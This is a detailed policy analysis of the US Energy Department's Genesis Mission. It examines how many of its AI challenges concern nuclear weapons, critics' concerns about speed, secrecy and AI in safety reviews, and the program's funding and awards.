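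That conclusion is reasonable for the laboratory as a whole, but little about Genesis follows from it. Livermore leads ten of the first Genesis projects, on subjects that include particle physics and quantum technology, and the budget figure cannot show what any of them is for. The group argues more convincingly that even a basic-science project may strengthen the staff, machines and AI models that weapons scientists also use. It does not show that this has happened in any particular project, but says the laboratory has not published the information needed to find out. It asks DOE to disclose each project's funding, location, contractors, new equipment and links to classified or weapons programs.

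### What the other groups have said

Few other groups have written about Genesis itself. The Arms Control Association, a Washington organization that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, has said a great deal about AI in the use of nuclear forces. In July 2026 its director, Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warned an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy about AI in early warning, targeting and command. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, repeated the warning in September, but he did not discuss Genesis or warhead design on either occasion. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, covered the same assembly for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and also emphasized the danger of losing human control over decisions.

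The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, has discussed work closer to what Genesis would do. On February 10, 2026, two days before DOE published its first challenges, the federation brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists eight uses of AI that they discussed, including weapons research such as simulating explosions and the aging of warheads. Participants thought this use might be less risky than having AI advise leaders in a crisis, which they saw as a possible source of extreme risk.

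The Union of Concerned Scientists and Nuclear Watch New Mexico have published recent work on plutonium pits, but no statement on Genesis has turned up from either group or from the Los Alamos Study Group. The available statements therefore don't show that the arms-control movement as a whole opposes Genesis. The direct objections come mainly from Livermore, while the larger organizations make arguments about speed, secrecy and AI without applying them to the program.

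Their worry about crisis decisions does apply to two of the threat-detection challenges. The Department of Energy wrote that its system for responding to nuclear and radiological attacks would cut response times "from days to hours" and strengthen deterrence by "embedding AI into critical decision loops". It also wrote that tracing nuclear material faster would show adversaries that misuse leads to "decisive American retribution". A panelist at the federation's meeting argued that delay can help in a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk. Getting an answer in hours rather than days is plainly better when evacuating a city after a dirty bomb, but it may not be when deciding whom to retaliate against.

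The federation suggests "firebreaks" that would require an agency to review and test an AI tool again, and get new authorization, before moving it from a supporting job to a more sensitive one. DOE promises human approval and testing in the attack-response challenge, but it doesn't distinguish advice for emergency crews from advice for leaders considering retaliation.

### Faster weapons and an arms race

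Critics argue that Genesis may feed an arms race. AI would make nuclear weapons quicker and cheaper to design and produce, as NNSA openly hopes, so officials would have less reason to turn down a new design. Rival governments, unsure how far the United States would go, would plan for the worst and build more weapons themselves. Washington would then treat their buildup as a reason to go faster.

Ziomek, a Livermore resident, wrote to a local newspaper after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting the largest US and Russian nuclear arsenals. In *Letter to the Editor*, she wrote that Genesis "must not be allowed to fuel that race". Specialists have also warned of an arms race, but in relation to other issues. Kimball said a "qualitative nuclear arms race" had already begun and that the American and Russian arsenals could soon grow for the first time in decades. In *Plutonium Pit Production*,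 Spaulding (2025) argued for the Union of Concerned Scientists that new pits are technically unnecessary and would encourage an arms race.

The push for speed extends well beyond Genesis. Liang (2026) described it for the Arms Control Association in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, using NNSA's budget request for fiscal 2027. In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress told NNSA to set up a program for developing weapons rapidly. The agency responded by combining parts of two older programs into "rapid and advanced capabilities", which is meant to design and test prototypes and deliver new nuclear capabilities sooner. NNSA asked for $499 million for the program, compared with $305 million for its component offices the year before. The agency also created a separate team to develop prototypes across the weapons complex.

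Liang found hints of three new weapons in another budget line, a $100 million "futures program". One is an air-delivered weapon, probably for attacking deeply buried targets. The other two may correspond to early studies of the WXX warhead and a future sea-based warhead. In a draft environmental study, NNSA also considered making up to 80 pits a year at Los Alamos and 125 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. National policy is still to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River.

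Liang's article, which is not about AI, both helps and hurts the case against Genesis. Congress and NNSA want weapons developed faster anyway, so canceling Genesis would not end the effort. But the new AI design tools would go to an agency that already has new weapons to design, which makes the second step of the argument more believable than if NNSA were only maintaining old warheads. The tools are less likely to increase the number of weapons, because software cannot replace a pit factory and the Savannah River plant is unfinished. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a science-policy think tank, summarizes one of the program's aims as "deploying more and better nuclear weapons". DOE's challenge on linking weapons designers and factories does promise "new weapons systems" sooner and at lower cost, but it sets no goal of a larger arsenal.

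Supporters answer that rivals are already moving. David Beck, who now runs NNSA's weapons programs, testified to the Senate as the nominee for that job the month before Trump launched Genesis. "Our adversaries are acting with increasing speed and boldness," he said, and the United States had to respond with urgency (The Washington Times, 2025). In written answers, the newspaper reported, he said he expected AI to become "an indispensable tool" for NNSA.

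Kimball agrees with Beck that the nuclear-armed states are upgrading their arsenals and that China is expanding its own. They disagree about whether rivals would slow down if the United States did. Kimball wants the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty to freeze their missile launchers and bombers at current numbers, a limit each could check from a distance. The best point in Beck's favor is that American restraint alone might achieve little if the others refused. But Beck's reply justifies taking part in an arms race more than it suggests there isn't one, since officials in Moscow and Beijing can say the same about Washington.

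Even a successful freeze would probably not restrict Genesis, because satellites that can count missile silos cannot measure how quickly a laboratory could design a warhead. That uncertainty gives rivals a reason to assume the worst, and DOE's confident language about a "revolution in weapons design and production" is unlikely to reassure them.

Tri-Valley CAREs objects to people using AI to do what they already do, only faster. Some of the replies from inside the laboratories address a different fear, that they are building something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Tri-Valley CAREs has not accused anyone of that. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons at Los Alamos, said in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), "They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all."

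### AI in safety reviews

Before dangerous work starts in a nuclear facility, the staff must analyze what could go wrong and set out controls to protect workers and neighbors. Engineers call this the safety basis. DOE wants AI to automate much of the analysis and paperwork, cutting the time for planning and documentation by more than half.

Tri-Valley CAREs warns that the AI could rely on an outdated record, misstate a requirement or miss a hazard, and sound more certain than it should. If nobody catches the mistake, workers may wear the wrong protective equipment, or a manager may allow a job that should not proceed. At Livermore the hazards include radiation, high explosives, lasers, contaminated buildings and earthquakes. The records the AI can search may also omit important facts, such as a shortage of trained staff or conflicting work in the same area.

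The group also worries that if AI lets a facility run experiments more often, the facility may handle more hazardous material and produce more waste, with less time for maintenance. Many small decisions to run more experiments could add up to a significant change for the surrounding town without anyone reviewing them together.

DOE replies that AI can make the work safer as well as faster. It argues that the present process is so slow and fragmented that it can "compromise safety". This is plausible, because an engineer searching a large collection of old documents can easily miss a requirement that software would find. DOE plans to build a trusted digital library of the rules, test the AI's output and keep a record of each search and decision. It says the tools will "support expert oversight". When Williams announced Aires Tide in June, he said that NNSA was "keeping human judgment firmly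 at the center", though he was talking about design and production in general.

But DOE also wrote that its "mostly well-intended policies" are "no longer compatible with the urgency" of NNSA's production mission, which makes the group's fear easier to understand. Faster drafting does no harm if experts still check the result as carefully as before, but spending less time on the checking could be dangerous. DOE does not say how much of the promised time saving would come from each.

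Careful testing could settle part of this dispute. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, and wanted agencies to test people and AI together. At a weapons plant, NNSA could insert errors into AI-written safety analyses and count how many the reviewers catch. Until someone does this, neither side has much evidence. Tri-Valley CAREs cites no accident or faulty safety analysis caused by AI at Livermore, and DOE's expectation of safer plants is a forecast.

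Other changes at DOE strengthen the group's case. *What's New*, Tri-Valley CAREs' news page, reports that senators have objected to a DOE plan to revise or eliminate 46 safety directives at nuclear facilities. It also reports that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at these sites, came to Livermore and said it "is being prevented from carrying out its mission". These disputes are separate from Genesis but matter to it, because an AI tool that follows the rules perfectly protects workers only as well as the rules do, and the board is one of the few outside bodies that could check the tool's work.

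### Secrecy and the promised safeguards

People who live near a weapons laboratory learn about it from environmental studies, safety analyses, cleanup reports and the minutes of public meetings. Tri-Valley CAREs fears that AI-assisted decisions will increasingly depend on classified data, proprietary software and internal outputs that never appear in such documents, so residents might learn what the laboratory decided but be unable to find out why.

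This is already close to the situation at Los Alamos. In August 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that the Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network. The government keeps the data secret and OpenAI keeps the inner workings of its models private, so outsiders can examine neither. Even a management study can be hard to get from DOE. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* reports that the group sued the department in August 2026 for a review of how NNSA leads and manages pit production. The lawsuit suggests that an AI system's records could also be hard to get, though it does not involve AI.

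Most of what Tri-Valley CAREs wants to know about Livermore is ordinary information about money, contractors, construction, electricity and water. DOE could probably publish much of this without helping anyone build a bomb. The group isn't asking for weapons designs, which have to stay secret.

The safeguards inside the classified work are harder to check. The Department of Energy promised several in the February list, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It described most of them as things it "must build" or "must establish", so those were still plans in February.

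| Promise | Where DOE makes it | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Attack response, experiments, handoff from design to production | Whether NNSA has published rules on which decisions need approval, but not how carefully people review them |
| Audit logs | Experiments, safety planning | Very little, unless NNSA releases summaries or lets cleared inspectors read the logs |
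| Red-teaming | Attack response, monitoring for proliferation | Whether tests took place and what they found, if NNSA publishes the results |
| Expert oversight | Safety planning, tracing nuclear material | Who is responsible and what qualifications they need, if NNSA publishes this |

DOE explicitly promises red-teaming only for the threat-detection challenges. For the weapons-production challenges, it mentions validated models, quality checks and tests of the AI's output. This wording commits NNSA to less, though these measures may turn out to be just as demanding.

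Human approval can also mean very different things. In a challenge on materials for nuclear deterrence, DOE wants AI agents to invent and test ways of purifying plutonium and to "deliver only the best options to scientists for review". The scientists would make the final choice without necessarily seeing what the AI had rejected. That may be acceptable for a chemical process they can test again in the laboratory, but this kind of approval would be a much weaker safeguard in a safety analysis, where the AI could leave out a hazard that later injures someone.

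An audit log is useful only if someone with a reason to look for mistakes can read it. Tri-Valley CAREs wants independent experts to verify AI systems in high-consequence nuclear work, and Ziomek wants an independent safety review of every high-risk decision. Kimball has asked for regular reporting and independent audits of AI in nuclear operations, which would be a sensible model for the laboratories too. Members of the safety board or cleared congressional staff could carry out the audits without making secrets public. DOE did not provide for an independent reviewer in any of its February nuclear-security challenges.

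## How many of the challenges concern nuclear weapons

Eight of the 26 challenges on the February list are NNSA's, one more than Scoles counted. Five concern weapons production and three concern threat detection. The July list has 33 challenges, but only six are nuclear and only three are about making weapons. All of these counts involve some judgment, because DOE did not sort the February list under headings and several of its titles give little idea of what the work is for.

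The Department of Energy gave each February challenge one page, so the page numbers can serve as challenge numbers. On each page it described a problem, an AI system that might solve it, DOE's qualifications for the job and the expected benefit to the country. It mentioned NNSA on only eight of the 26 pages, those for challenges 12 and 20 to 26.

### The five weapons-production challenges

Number 12, on materials for "strategic deterrence", is the one missing from Scoles's article. Before engineers can use a new material in a weapon, they have to qualify it, or prove that it meets the requirements. DOE wants to automate the invention, testing and approval of materials as a single process. Physics simulations would identify promising candidates, and robotic laboratories would test them and return results to improve the simulations. Software would assemble the evidence for approval in a form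 that several sites could share. Sensors would detect production faults early enough to correct them, so DOE expects to need much less qualification testing.

There is little doubt that this challenge is weapons work. It includes the AI agents for purifying plutonium, which DOE hopes will shorten the process from months to days. Plutonium builds up americium as it ages, and Los Alamos has to remove the americium before turning old plutonium into new pits. DOE mentions benefits for civilian manufacturers too, but it first promises the timely delivery of "strategic components for deterrence".

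In challenge 21, DOE wants software that can search its archive of old experiments and weapons tests. The software would also work out an object's three-dimensional shape from drawings and pictures, then divide that shape into the small cells that a physics simulation needs. A scientist could then simulate a device from an old test and compare the result with what happened. DOE expects to cut manual cataloging by a factor of about ten. It wants the archive for "continued research, design, and production", though it also mentions treaty verification.

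Number 22 concerns experimental facilities that can't handle all the experiments NNSA's scientists want to run. Slow planning and paperwork add to the backlog. DOE proposed an AI "facility operating system" that would schedule experiments, adjust them while they run and compare live measurements with simulations. Scientists would learn more from each experiment and so need fewer of them. DOE says this would speed up decisions about the stockpile, and that drug companies and aircraft makers could use similar systems.

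Challenge 23, on the handoff from weapons designers to manufacturers, is the most openly military of the eight. DOE wants a "nuclear security enterprise twin", a linked set of computer models covering both the weapons and the plants that make them. If an engineer changed the shape of a part, a fast, approximate physics model would estimate how well the part would work, a factory model would estimate how hard it would be to make, and AI agents would use both estimates to suggest a better version. Engineers could then find manufacturing problems before the handoff instead of after it. DOE also wants NNSA to rely more on such models and less on documents when it certifies weapons.

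Challenge 25 covers the safety reviews that worry Tri-Valley CAREs. The AI would draft safety analyses and work plans, and would set up and run large numbers of simulations on its own. This challenge belongs with the production challenges, though one could call it a safety challenge. DOE complains that the present rules hold up weapons production, and it lists "faster delivery of manufactured components" among the promised benefits.

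The label "weapons-production" is broad. Someone who regards the archive and the experiments as upkeep of existing warheads could reasonably exclude both. That would leave three challenges (12 percent of the list), which cover materials, the handoff to manufacturers, and safety reviews at the plants.

DOE was more precise about some of its promises than others. Power Magazine drew attention to the measurable targets in the February document, such as halving the time to deploy nuclear power. NNSA's challenges also include a few, such as the time saving in safety reviews. The most ambitious promise was about new weapons systems, but DOE wrote only that they would take "a fraction of the traditional time and cost", so it would be hard to show later that NNSA had missed that target.

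### The three threat-detection challenges

Challenge 20 is for the Nuclear Emergency Support Teams, NNSA's specialists in responding to nuclear and radiological emergencies. They still review much of their data by hand, and their current AI models cannot adapt well as new readings arrive. DOE wants its attack-response system to keep learning during an emergency and to show officials several possible scenarios and how uncertain each estimate is. It expects fewer false alarms and thinks civilian emergency crews and other countries could adapt the tools.

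Challenge 24, on proliferation, covers nuclear know-how as well as material. Global demand for civilian nuclear power is growing, so analysts have more legitimate activity to watch. The AI would search satellite images, sensor readings, public information and government records for anything unusual, then prepare the evidence for an analyst with a confidence score.

Challenge 26 concerns nuclear forensics, the work of finding out where nuclear material came from, whether it is loose material or debris from a bomb. The AI would combine images of a sample, the light or radiation it gives off, and the shape and texture of its particles to infer the process that produced it. Portable tools would let a team begin the analysis at the scene, and DOE expects to eliminate delays that now last several days.

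Threat detection and weapons design draw on some of the same knowledge. DOE plans to use its archive of nuclear tests for the forensic work, and under challenge 21 it would digitize the same kind of records for weapons scientists. The two purposes still differ enough that the work should be counted separately, because an AI that traces smuggled uranium does not help anyone build a warhead faster.

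The eight NNSA challenges make up 31 percent of the February list. Weapons production accounts for 19 percent and threat detection for 12 percent.

### Why other people counted differently

Scientific American's descriptions match challenges 20 to 26, and none fits the materials challenge. Scoles may have omitted it on purpose, because she called her seven "the most direct nuclear-security challenges". But purifying plutonium seems no less direct than digitizing old photographs.

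An oversight is more likely. Her seven come together at the end of the list, and all have "nuclear" in their titles. The materials challenge comes much earlier, between data centers and autonomous laboratories, and its title doesn't include the word. Yet the Department of Energy evidently considered the subject important, since its April fact sheet, published two months before the article, summed up its national-security challenges in one sentence that mentioned only the stockpile and "defense-ready materials".

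The mistake made Scoles's case look slightly weaker than it was. With the materials challenge included, the nuclear share rises from 27 to 31 percent and the weapons-production share from 15 to 19 percent.

Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, counted only three challenges on weapons and deterrence, a much lower number: emergency response, the handoff from design to production, and nuclear forensics. It filed four others under civil nuclear development, including the archive of weapons tests and the safety reviews at weapons plants, and did not mention the materials challenge. The civil label is wrong for the safety reviews, since the magazine's own summary quotes DOE on "NNSA's modernisation and production mission". The mistake is understandable because "Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities" sounds like a plan for civilian reactors, and "the Nuclear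 Enterprise" could mean the power industry.

The Institute for Progress sorted the challenges by the kind of improvement they offered and put six under national security. Those six include the materials challenge that Scoles missed, but also critical minerals, which is not an NNSA challenge. The institute classed the experimental facilities as basic science and the safety reviews as cost reduction, and gave the historic data its own category. It warned that its groups overlapped. A project can cut costs and serve weapons production at the same time, so the institute's grouping does not really contradict a count of eight.

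### Borderline cases

The hardest case is number 7, on cleaning up nuclear waste. DOE has about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste in tanks, and it estimates the total cost of its cleanup at $540 billion. Much of the tank waste comes from making plutonium for weapons at Hanford in Washington State and at the Savannah River Site. DOE would train an AI model on more than 30 years of records from its waste-processing plants so engineers could better predict whether a process that works in the laboratory will work at full scale.

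This challenge exists because of nuclear weapons, but it would not help to make or maintain them. DOE's Office of Environmental Management does the cleanup, and the stated benefits are reusing nuclear materials for energy and medicine and reusing old sites for energy. The challenge should therefore be left out of the count. Including it would bring the total to nine challenges, or 35 percent.

Critical minerals, number 4, have a weaker connection to nuclear weapons. DOE wrote that dependence on foreign suppliers "threatens national security", and a weapons plant presumably needs some of these minerals, but so do makers of batteries and wind turbines. DOE used the phrase "national security" in five of the 18 challenges outside NNSA, including those on civilian reactors and autonomous laboratories. Adding all five to NNSA's eight would make half the list a security program, which stretches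 the term too far.

DOE also did not use the phrase "national security" in the challenges on deterrence materials, historic data or experimental capacity, which are some of the clearest cases of nuclear-weapons work. Searching the document for it would therefore find a civilian reactor program but not the work on plutonium.

### The July list

The expanded list is undated, but the White House announced the new challenges in a press release that its index dates to July 22, 2026, the day of the Genesis summit in Washington. FedScoop's report on the summit, *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), gave the total as 33. July 22 is therefore the best date for the list, although the full document may have gone online a few days later. The White House announcement also described a challenge on natural resources that is not among the 33. The Department of Energy has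 since posted a copy with small corrections that do not change the substance of the nuclear challenges.

The Department of Energy sorted this list under five headings, from health to national defense. The largest group, "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats," has nine of the 33 challenges, or 27 percent. Scoles reported the same share for February, but the match does not by itself show that nothing had changed.

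The two figures measure different things, because three of the nine challenges are not about nuclear weapons. One would detect new diseases and engineered pathogens, and another would help experts find hidden faults in software that the government and critical infrastructure depend on. The third, "Ensuring American Space Superiority", is mostly about NASA's engineering work, including a base on the Moon, despite its military-sounding title. The other six concern nuclear weapons and make up 18 percent of the full list. Three are about making weapons and three are about threats from others, or 9 percent each.

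DOE did not explain what had happened to the February challenges, but comparing the texts gives a fairly clear picture.

| February challenge | Type | July list |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Materials for deterrence | Weapons production | Same title |
| 20. Emergency response | Threat detection | Same title |
| 21. Historic nuclear data | Weapons production | Apparently merged into one deterrence challenge |
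| 22. Experimental capacity | Weapons production | Apparently merged into the same challenge |
| 23. Handoff from design to production | Weapons production | Apparently merged into the same challenge |
| 24. Proliferation | Threat detection | New title |
| 25. Safety reviews and production | Weapons production | Apparently merged into the same challenge |
| 26. Nuclear forensics | Threat detection | Slightly shorter title |
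| None | Weapons production | New challenge on weapon design |

The merged challenge is titled "Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes". DOE complains of crowded experimental facilities, slow paperwork, scattered data and work that depends on several sites at once, all problems it also raised in February. AI would help plan experiments and compare the results with simulations. It would then use those results, along with historical data on the stockpile, to advise on the design of parts, how easily a plant could make them, and the condition of existing weapons. DOE wants a "more responsive nuclear weapons enterprise" that can "shift the strategic calculus of peer adversaries", meaning rivals would have to reconsider their own plans.

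The July list leaves out parts of the February plans. DOE still mentions "document-heavy workflows" as a cause of delay, but it no longer describes AI that would write safety analyses, the target of cutting planning time by half, or the detailed plan for digitizing the archive. DOE may have dropped these projects or only shortened their descriptions. People living near a weapons plant cannot tell from the list which it did, and the difference matters a good deal to them.

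DOE also revised the threat-detection challenges. The February version was about keeping nuclear materials away from "rogue and dangerous actors" and helping to prosecute them. The July version is about detecting "nuclear weapons development by our adversaries", which is closer to spying on other governments than to catching smugglers. The forensics challenge no longer mentions dirty bombs and has more on reconstructing a device's design after it has exploded. For emergency response, DOE added partly autonomous drones and robots that would survey dangerous areas, but omitted its February promises of red-teaming and human approval.

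### The new challenge on weapon design

The most important addition is "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems", the challenge that DOE shares with the Department of War. It covers whole weapons, both conventional and nuclear, and their parts. DOE argues that traditional design takes too many people and too many years. It calls large metal castings (made by pouring molten metal into a mold) and forgings (made by pressing hot metal into shape) a "key bottleneck".

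Much of what DOE wants to automate is routine simulation work. A designer starts with requirements, such as the heat and stress that a part must survive. An AI agent would turn these into simulation settings, divide the part's shape into cells, and adjust the cells as the design changed. Other agents would choose the physical tests likely to be most informative, then sort the results so that experts looked at the important ones first. A coordinating program would let engineers and physicists watch the process, redirect it, and see the reasons for each choice.

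Engineers already do all of these steps, and the preparation can take up a lot of their time. None of the steps requires an AI that can invent a warhead by itself, so the proposal is more believable than its title might suggest. The promise to cut development "from years to months" is harder to judge because DOE gave no estimate of how much of the present delay comes from design work. Faster simulation would not remove the time a foundry needs to cast a large part or a laboratory needs to test it, though better designs might mean fewer attempts.

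DOE defends the rush by pointing to its rivals' "clear intent to accelerate their own weapon development", much as Beck did in the Senate.

FedScoop listed weapon design among the new challenges, but DOE had already promised a "revolution in weapons design and production" in February, in the challenge on the handoff between designers and manufacturers. The February plan was mainly about getting laboratories and plants to work together, with better designs as one result. In July, DOE made designing "novel" components a goal in its own right and extended it to conventional weapons. The word "stewardship", which DOE had used in February for the archive and the experiments, does not fit this work.

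DOE's document lists the new challenge under protection from emerging threats, while the White House release lists it under industrial strength. A count of security challenges by heading would therefore include it only if based on DOE's document.

### A smaller share and plainer language

The share of challenges concerning weapons production fell from 19 percent in February to 9 percent in July. All 18 challenges outside NNSA remained separate entries, some with new titles, and other agencies helped add nine more on subjects such as childhood cancer and space data. Only the weapons challenges seem to have been combined, so the decline does not show that DOE had lost interest in weapons.

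If DOE had kept the four merged challenges separate, the July list would have 36 entries, and six of them, or 17 percent, would be about weapons production. Most of the drop from 19 percent therefore comes from putting four projects under one title, and only a small part comes from the new civilian challenges. Keeping the four separate would also raise the share of nuclear challenges of all kinds from 18 percent to 25 percent.

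DOE became more open about what some of the work was for. The title of the new design challenge contains the word "weapon", which no title on the February list did. In the text of that challenge, DOE promises nuclear capabilities "much faster" and a lasting lead in "the pace of weapons innovation". The February document was also blunt in places, especially about the handoff to manufacturers, but not until page 23.

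DOE also added weapons work to the microelectronics challenge, which most people would call civilian. The February version mentioned national security only in general terms. The July version says that chips for national-security uses must withstand shock, vibration and radiation, and that designing and certifying them faster would strengthen the nuclear deterrent. The challenge remains under the industrial heading, next to data centers. Counting it as weapons production would raise the total to four, or 12 percent, but most of it is still about commercial chips and AI computing.

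Titles are also a poor measure of priority because a challenge may be a new commitment or an existing program with a new name. According to the Institute for Progress, DOE drew most of the February challenges from research already under way at its laboratories. DOE also did not rank the challenges, so a single challenge could involve a handful of researchers or work at several factories.

None of the challenge titles mentions flight testing, yet the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide* (2026) presented a flight-test vehicle as the platform's first tangible result. Spending on each challenge would be a better guide to DOE's priorities than the titles, but neither list includes a budget.

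## Where the money has gone

DOE has announced nearly 300 Genesis awards, all on subjects that its civilian offices chose. NNSA pays for its AI work from separate funds, and it is unclear how much of that work belongs to Genesis. The spending therefore supports Scoles less than the list of challenges does. The largest sum from a plainly military source comes from the Department of War, which has promised roughly 30 percent of the $5 billion that the White House announced in July, but most of that is for a budget year that had not yet begun.

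News reports on Genesis often mix up requests, appropriations and awards. The president requests money, Congress appropriates it, and only then can an agency award it to a research team. Congress turns down many requests, so a requested sum is weak evidence of what DOE is doing now. The government's fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026.

### A competition without NNSA

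The Department of Energy expected to award $293.76 million through the RFA it issued in March, using that year's budget and money left over from earlier ones. Six of its offices took part, but NNSA did not. One of the six was the Office of Science, and the other five deal with nuclear power, electricity, critical minerals, fossil and geothermal energy, and the cleanup of old nuclear sites.

Applicants could choose from 21 topics, of which nuclear cleanup comes closest to weapons. DOE based 17 of them on the February list of 26 challenges, leaving out nine, and added four on the needs of the Genesis platform. Eight of the omitted challenges are almost certainly NNSA's, because no NNSA office took part and the fields in which DOE invited applications, from biotechnology to fusion, include no weapons work. The ninth appears to be the challenge on constructing and running buildings, which doesn't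 fit any of the fields well. If DOE left out a civilian challenge too, it was probably not trying to hide the weapons work and may simply have offered the topics that the six offices wanted to fund.

DOE divided each topic into narrower focus areas and named the program responsible for each. Under manufacturing, for example, the fusion program wanted digital twins (detailed computer models of real equipment) to help engineers design and make parts for fusion plants. A Phase I award is worth $500,000 to $750,000 and lasts nine months, in which the team has to demonstrate a way of doing research with AI and measure how much the AI helps. Phase II awards are larger and last three years. Every team needed partners from different kinds of institution, such as a university and a national laboratory. NNSA's laboratories could apply on the same terms as the other national laboratories.

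### Who won the awards

*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy (DOE) chose 278 projects in July from more than 5,000 applications, or about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of the projects (60 percent), and national laboratories lead 87. Companies lead 19 but take part in many more. DOE counted 157 companies among the participating institutions, compared with 142 universities. The largest project, at $60 million, is on civilian nuclear energy. DOE selected all of these projects for negotiation and kept the right to cancel any of them.

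In October the Department of Energy announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, along with six more Phase I projects. MIT will speed up calculations in particle physics, the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures, and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of its demonstration fusion device. Universities lead at least six of the 12, civilian laboratories at least two, and companies at least one.

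One of these projects does have an obvious military use. Fermilab, a civilian physics laboratory, will use AI to design microchips that can withstand space, extreme cold and high radiation. Physicists need such chips for their own instruments, but in its July list DOE also asks for radiation-resistant chips to strengthen the nuclear deterrent. This is the kind of dual use Sokhansanj described to Scoles, and it would be hard to avoid in any microelectronics program.

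DOE's July figures combine the weapons laboratories with the other laboratories, so what the weapons laboratories won is harder to determine. Livermore's ten projects are more than a tenth of those led by laboratories, and their subjects are civilian. DOE's civilian offices are therefore paying a weapons laboratory to do civilian research. This research may still help the weapons program indirectly, as Tri-Valley CAREs argues, but funding it is very different from passing off weapons work as science.

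DOE gave the first-year total as 297 projects, but the 278 awards in July and 18 in October add up to 296. It did not explain the difference.

The dollar amounts are further apart. The nuclear-energy project and the 12 larger awards come to $219 million. Even if DOE gave each of the other 283 projects the Phase I minimum, they would add $141 million or so, for a total of about $360 million, well above the $293.76 million in the RFA. DOE will probably pay for the later years of the three-year projects from future budgets, in which case some of the awards depend on money that Congress has not yet appropriated. In March, DOE envisioned Phase II awards of three to five times the size of a Phase I award, or less than $4 million each, but the 12 larger awards in October average more than $13 million.

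The 297 awards are only weak evidence against Scoles's argument. NNSA did not take part in the competition, so there was almost no chance that a weapons project would win an award. The awards don't prove that Genesis is a civilian program, because they cover only the civilian part of DOE.

### NNSA's own AI money

Congress gave NNSA $115 million for AI in the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025), part of the budget law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025. NNSA must use the money for "accelerating nuclear national security missions" and has until September 30, 2029, to do so. The AI money was about 3 percent of the nearly $3.9 billion that the section gave NNSA, which also included $1 billion to speed up construction and $400 million for the warhead of a new sea-launched cruise missile.

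The law also gave DOE $150 million for civilian work on AI for science, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that sorted the February challenges. DOE has used that money for two projects that it calls its first activities in support of Genesis. One is the American Science Cloud, where researchers are meant to share data and computing. The other is a consortium that prepares scientific data and trains AI models on it.

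NNSA received 43 percent of the $265 million for AI, a larger share than its 31 percent of the February challenges. These funding figures are the most direct public comparison of the two sides of DOE, and they support Scoles. But Congress set the funding amounts more than four months before Genesis existed, so they are better evidence of what lawmakers wanted from AI at DOE than of how officials designed the program.

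The civilian side has also received much more since then. IFP put DOE's awards for building the platform at $320 million, not counting the RFA, and wrote that most of the money for both came from DOE's regular annual budget. Those awards probably include some of the $150 million, so adding all the figures together would overstate the total. NNSA also contributes to the platform. DOE wrote in the RFA that its cloud and model projects were working with "teams funded by the NNSA" to build it, but gave no amount.

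Most of the $32.8 billion that NNSA requested for fiscal 2027 is for work that would continue without Genesis, so the agency's whole budget can't be counted as Genesis spending. The $115 million for AI, which NNSA can spend over several years, equals about a third of 1 percent of that one-year request.

### The 2027 request and Congress

In its fiscal 2027 budget, the White House asked for $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at the civilian laboratories Argonne and Oak Ridge. A new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum at DOE would manage the money and support Genesis, although IFP noted that Trump requested nothing for Genesis by name. The White House also asked for $3.6 billion more for nuclear security, but mainly for NNSA's ordinary work on the deterrent.

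Neither chamber of Congress agreed to the $1.2 billion, Wilkinson (2026) reported on November 23 in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Neither rejected Genesis itself, and the House Appropriations Committee proposed $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, $125 million more than in 2026, with increases for AI, including Genesis. The committee also asked for more detail on what the program and its infrastructure would cost, according to the geoscience society AGU (2026).

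The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own draft on November 12. Wilkinson reported that the draft recommended a ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. The ceiling limits what the offices can spend but does not guarantee them that amount. It is less than 40 percent of what the White House wanted for the new AI office alone, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

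Congress had passed neither version by late November. DOE and its laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having", and that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress".

The House was more generous to the weapons program. Its bill would fully fund every major modification of existing warheads, as well as "new warhead capabilities". It would give NNSA a total of $27 billion, according to *House Energy and Water passes request for $27 billion for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). That was less than the White House wanted but more than three times the budget of the Office of Science. Genesis would be an odd cover for weapons spending, because Congress funds warheads openly and has been much more hesitant to fund Genesis.

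### What the $5 billion covers

The best-known figure, the "more than $5 billion" that the White House announced on July 22, is not the prize money for DOE's competition, which DOE announced the same day. Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, reported that the 278 awards would share up to $5 billion, and The Next Web's summary of Stan's article also treated the two as the same money. Awards would then average $18 million per project, but a Phase I award is worth at most $750,000.

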